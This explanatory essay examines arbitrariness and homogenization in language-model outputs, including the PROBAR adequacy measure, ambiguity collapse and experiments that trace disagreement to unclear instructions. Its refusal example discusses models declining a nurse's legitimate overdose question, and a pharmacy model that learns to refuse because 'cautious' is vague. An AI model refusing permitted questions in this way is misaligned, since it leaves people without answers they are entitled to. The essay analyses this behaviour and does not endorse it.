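Creel and Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone. They think that when a lender's model rejects someone who would have repaid the loan, "arbitrary" most plausibly means that the model serves the lender's own aims badly. But a lender has no duty to its applicants to make money efficiently. It does wrong them if it breaks a promise about its criteria or discriminates by race, but the broken promise or the discrimination makes the decision wrong, not its arbitrariness.

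If every lender uses the same rule, however, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Creel and Hellman object to this exclusion even when the rule is accurate, though accuracy gives the rule some justification. They think the harm depends on how many decision-makers share the rule and how much the opportunity matters.

Creel and Hellman's argument covers employers and lenders, who may largely pursue their own interests. A pharmacy has a duty to its patients, so if it gives a patient the wrong dose, it wrongs that patient even if every other pharmacy gets the dose right. By their reasoning, the wrong lies in the bad advice, whether or not another seed would have produced better advice. Disagreement between runs matters here mainly because it shows that some of them are giving bad advice.

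Uniform decisions are not always bad. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) says that an individual experiences outcome homogenization when every system they deal with fails them, but it accepts that some people are justifiably rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with agriculture. It also examines the objection that a shared algorithm gives people too little power to work for a better outcome and too much power to game the system.

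### Consistency for one person or variety across providers

The two worries call for opposite remedies. In their tutorial, Ganesh and Watson-Daniels suggest combining models to reduce conflicting outcomes and choosing randomly among models to reduce homogenization. If every provider adopted the same combined model, no patient's advice would depend on the choice of provider, but a patient who got bad advice from one provider would get it from all of them. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this can happen even when providers share only some components rather than a whole model.

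Gur-Arieh and Lee discuss this tension in *Consistently Arbitrary or Arbitrarily Consistent* (2025). Ganesh and Watson-Daniels cite that paper for four considerations, which the table applies to three free-text cases.

| Consideration | Maximum dose of a medicine | Refusal to answer a question about overdoses | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a single correct answer? | Usually | Often not, because it depends on values | No |
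| Can the person try again elsewhere? | Yes, but they may act on the first answer | Only if other models answer | Yes |
| Could identical prompts need different answers? | Yes, if the prompt omits the patient's weight | Yes, because a nurse and a person in crisis may write the same words | Yes, because tastes differ |
| Is the provider public or private? | Matters, since people expect equal treatment from a public health service | Matters for the same reason | Rarely matters |

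There is a strong case for giving the same dose on every run, provided that the dose is correct. If the prompt omits the patient's weight, every run should ask for it. Variety in the poem is harmless and often welcome.

Disagreement about refusals is harder to judge. Creel and Hellman's argument suggests that a refusal does little harm if another model answers the nurse's question, but if every model refuses for the same poor reason, the nurse gets no answer. When a request is plainly dangerous, however, every model should refuse, and even one run that answers is a serious failure. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* adds that a platform may not notice that it restricts too much or too little if it cannot tell correct decisions from wrong or arbitrary ones. An analyst therefore has to check which refusals were justified before deciding whether disagreement about them is a problem.

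### Checking whether each answer is adequate

A sameness test shows whether two answers differ, but not whether either is good enough, which Ilia and Aziz (2024) measure directly in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*. Their goal, like that of semantic entropy, was to predict when a single model would answer wrongly, but they objected to treating differences in meaning as a sign of error.

Their example is the question "What is a date?", which has several good answers because the word has several meanings. Semantic entropy is highest when a model's answers all differ, whether they are all good or some are wrong. It is low when a model mostly repeats the same nonsense.

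Ilia and Aziz propose PROBAR, the total probability that a model gives to adequate responses. The analyst samples $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$, and a judge $a$ labels each answer separately as adequate or inadequate. The estimate is the share of adequate answers:

$$\mathrm{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a(x, y_n) = \text{adequate}]$$

They tested it on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten answers per prompt. For each measure, they calculated how often a random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random wrong one. They used three datasets:

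- Abg-COQA asks questions about a passage. The test set had 123 ambiguous and 123 unambiguous questions.
- AmbigQA asks knowledge questions. They used 1,070 ambiguous ones.
- The Provo Corpus contains beginnings of texts, with about 40 human suggestions for the next word of each. They used 100 of these beginnings, plus 100 cases in which the model saw the wrong one.

PROBAR did better than semantic entropy in every comparison except a near-tie on Abg-COQA and the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. Answers to AmbigQA varied mostly in wording, which semantic entropy handles well. PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz think this is because it catches errors that a model repeats with high confidence.

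However, the comparison favours PROBAR on the question-answering tasks, where it used a newer language model to judge whether answers were plausible, while semantic entropy used an entailment model. Part of PROBAR's advantage may come from using a more capable model to grade a weaker one.

That judge was also often wrong, agreeing with the human labels on about 76% to 77% of answers to 50 hand-labelled Abg-COQA questions. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 20% to 28% of the inadequate answers and rejected 20% to 29% of the adequate ones. Ilia and Aziz chose this judge partly because it did well on these same labels, so its accuracy on new questions may be lower. They did not check the AmbigQA judge against human labels. All the tasks had short answers.

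OPT dates from 2022, and the same figures imply that only 36% to 53% of its sampled answers to those 50 questions were adequate. The size of PROBAR's advantage is therefore a poor guide to current models, which may make fewer and more plausible errors that a judge could find harder to detect. The distinction between varied and inadequate answers does not depend on the model.

### How adequacy changes the reading of a score

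PROBAR describes one model, but its labels can also help separate arbitrary disagreement between two runs from acceptable variety. The following example uses invented numbers. Two runs each answer questions from two tenants about their deposits. In both cases, recommending a letter or mediation is adequate, but recommending that the tenant give up is inadequate because the landlord clearly owes the money.

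| | Letter | Mediation | Give up | PROBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, run A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Question 1, run B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| Question 2, run A | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Question 2, run B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% |

Question 2 has the same percentages as question 1, except that those for mediation and giving up are swapped. The measures of disagreement do not depend on what the classes mean, so both questions have 63% disagreement between runs and 9% excess disagreement.

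Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the two runs' PROBAR values. If no meaning class mixes adequate and inadequate answers, the probability that exactly one of two answers is adequate is

$$r_A(1-r_B) + r_B(1-r_A)$$

For question 1 this is 18%, and the remaining 45 points of disagreement are between two adequate answers. For question 2 it is 54%, which leaves only 9 points between adequate answers. (With more than one inadequate class, some disagreement could also be between two inadequate answers.)

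The difference in PROBAR shows how switching runs would change a tenant's chance of getting inadequate advice. On question 1 the difference is zero, so the chance is the same with either run. On question 2, switching from run A to run B raises the chance from 30% to 60%. A poor judge that accepted 80% of adequate answers and 28% of inadequate ones, like the judge in Ilia and Aziz's check of the largest OPT model, would measure this 30-point difference as about 16 points.

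Disagreement between adequate answers can still matter. Two treatment plans may each be sound but endanger a patient who asks twice and combines them. A public agency may have two defensible readings of a rule but still have to apply the same one to every applicant. An analyst should therefore report conflicts between adequate answers separately from other disagreements, rather than discard them.

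### When models agree without good grounds

Low disagreement can also mislead. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate people would normally have about the meaning. For example, an employer may ask a model which applicant is most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or the ability to work with a team, but the model may name one person as if the answer were a fact.

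Gur-Arieh and colleagues divide the risks of a model choosing one meaning for an ambiguous term into three levels. People may lose the chance to think the question through, they may act on a standard they would not have chosen, and one meaning may gradually crowd out the others across society. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice leads to one of these harms. They think models differ from people, who also settle ambiguous terms all the time, because so many people consult models, users often treat the output as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal.

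If "qualified" is interpreted the same way in every run, all the measures of multiplicity are zero, even if other interpretations are reasonable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models asked to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups, although some reasonable ideas of fairness require taking those differences into account. An adequacy judge that makes the same assumption may label every answer adequate and miss the problem.

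Disagreement between judge models can also be read as arbitrary or as acceptable variety. He et al. treated conflicting verdicts on written principles as inconsistency and looked for ways to reduce it. Gur-Arieh et al. see the same conflicts as evidence of several reasonable moral positions, and argue that agreement among the judges might be more troubling because it would create the impression of a single correct reading.

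That argument is convincing for terms that people dispute, but disagreement between runs doesn't solve the problem. If half the runs define "qualified" by productivity and half by leadership, each employer still sees only one definition. To look for ambiguity collapse, an analyst could ask several people to interpret the term independently and record how often the models' answers mention more than one meaning. If people disagree but nearly every answer presents the same meaning as settled, low multiplicity is not reassuring.

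### Finding the cause of disagreement about written instructions

Developers may also want to know whether disagreement between runs is a sign of a flaw in their written instructions. In their stress test, Zhang and colleagues linked disagreement between finished models to problems in a specification, but they did not retrain any models to test the cause. The following experiment tests it directly by retraining models.

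Suppose a pharmacy's instructions tell its model to be "cautious" about sleeping tablets. Staff write training examples that follow the instructions. After fine-tuning, some runs refuse a question about taking the tablets with wine, while others answer with a warning. The cause may be a gap in the instructions, which do not say whether caution means refusing. The instructions may instead be clear enough, but the training set may have too few examples of such questions. Or the disagreement may be noise from the seeds, the sampled answers or the judge.

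To separate these causes, the pharmacy can train three new groups of runs and measure each on the same prompts. The table shows the results to expect if only one cause is present.

| New group | Gap in the text | Too little training | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text and data, new seeds | Disagreement stays | Disagreement stays | Disagreement falls |
| Clarified text, same number of examples | Falls | Stays | Falls only as much as with new seeds |
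| Original text, more examples | Stays | Falls | Falls only as much as with new seeds |

For the second group, staff rewrite the examples to follow the clarified text but keep the same training prompts, since a change in prompts could otherwise explain the result.

The group with new seeds is important because choosing prompts for their high disagreement inflates the original score. Suppose excess disagreement on 40 such prompts was 20% in the original runs, and is 14% with new seeds, 4% with the clarified text and 12% with more examples. Compared with the new-seed group, clarifying the text lowered excess disagreement by 10 percentage points and adding examples lowered it by only 2, which may be due to chance. Without that group, the pharmacy would have credited these changes with 16 and 8 points.

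Disagreement can fall after examples are added even if the text was unclear. If most staff read "cautious" as "refuse", more examples could teach every run to refuse. The runs would then agree, but the text would still be unclear, and the majority's reading would have become policy without anyone deciding on it. To detect this, the pharmacy can ask several people to apply the text independently to the same prompts. If they split between refusing and answering, the text is unclear even if all the runs agree.

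As with judge instructions, clarifying the text can change the rule, so its writers should confirm that the new wording still matches their intent. The causes can also occur together. A fourth group with both the clarified text and more examples would show whether the clearer rule works only when the model is given enough examples of it.
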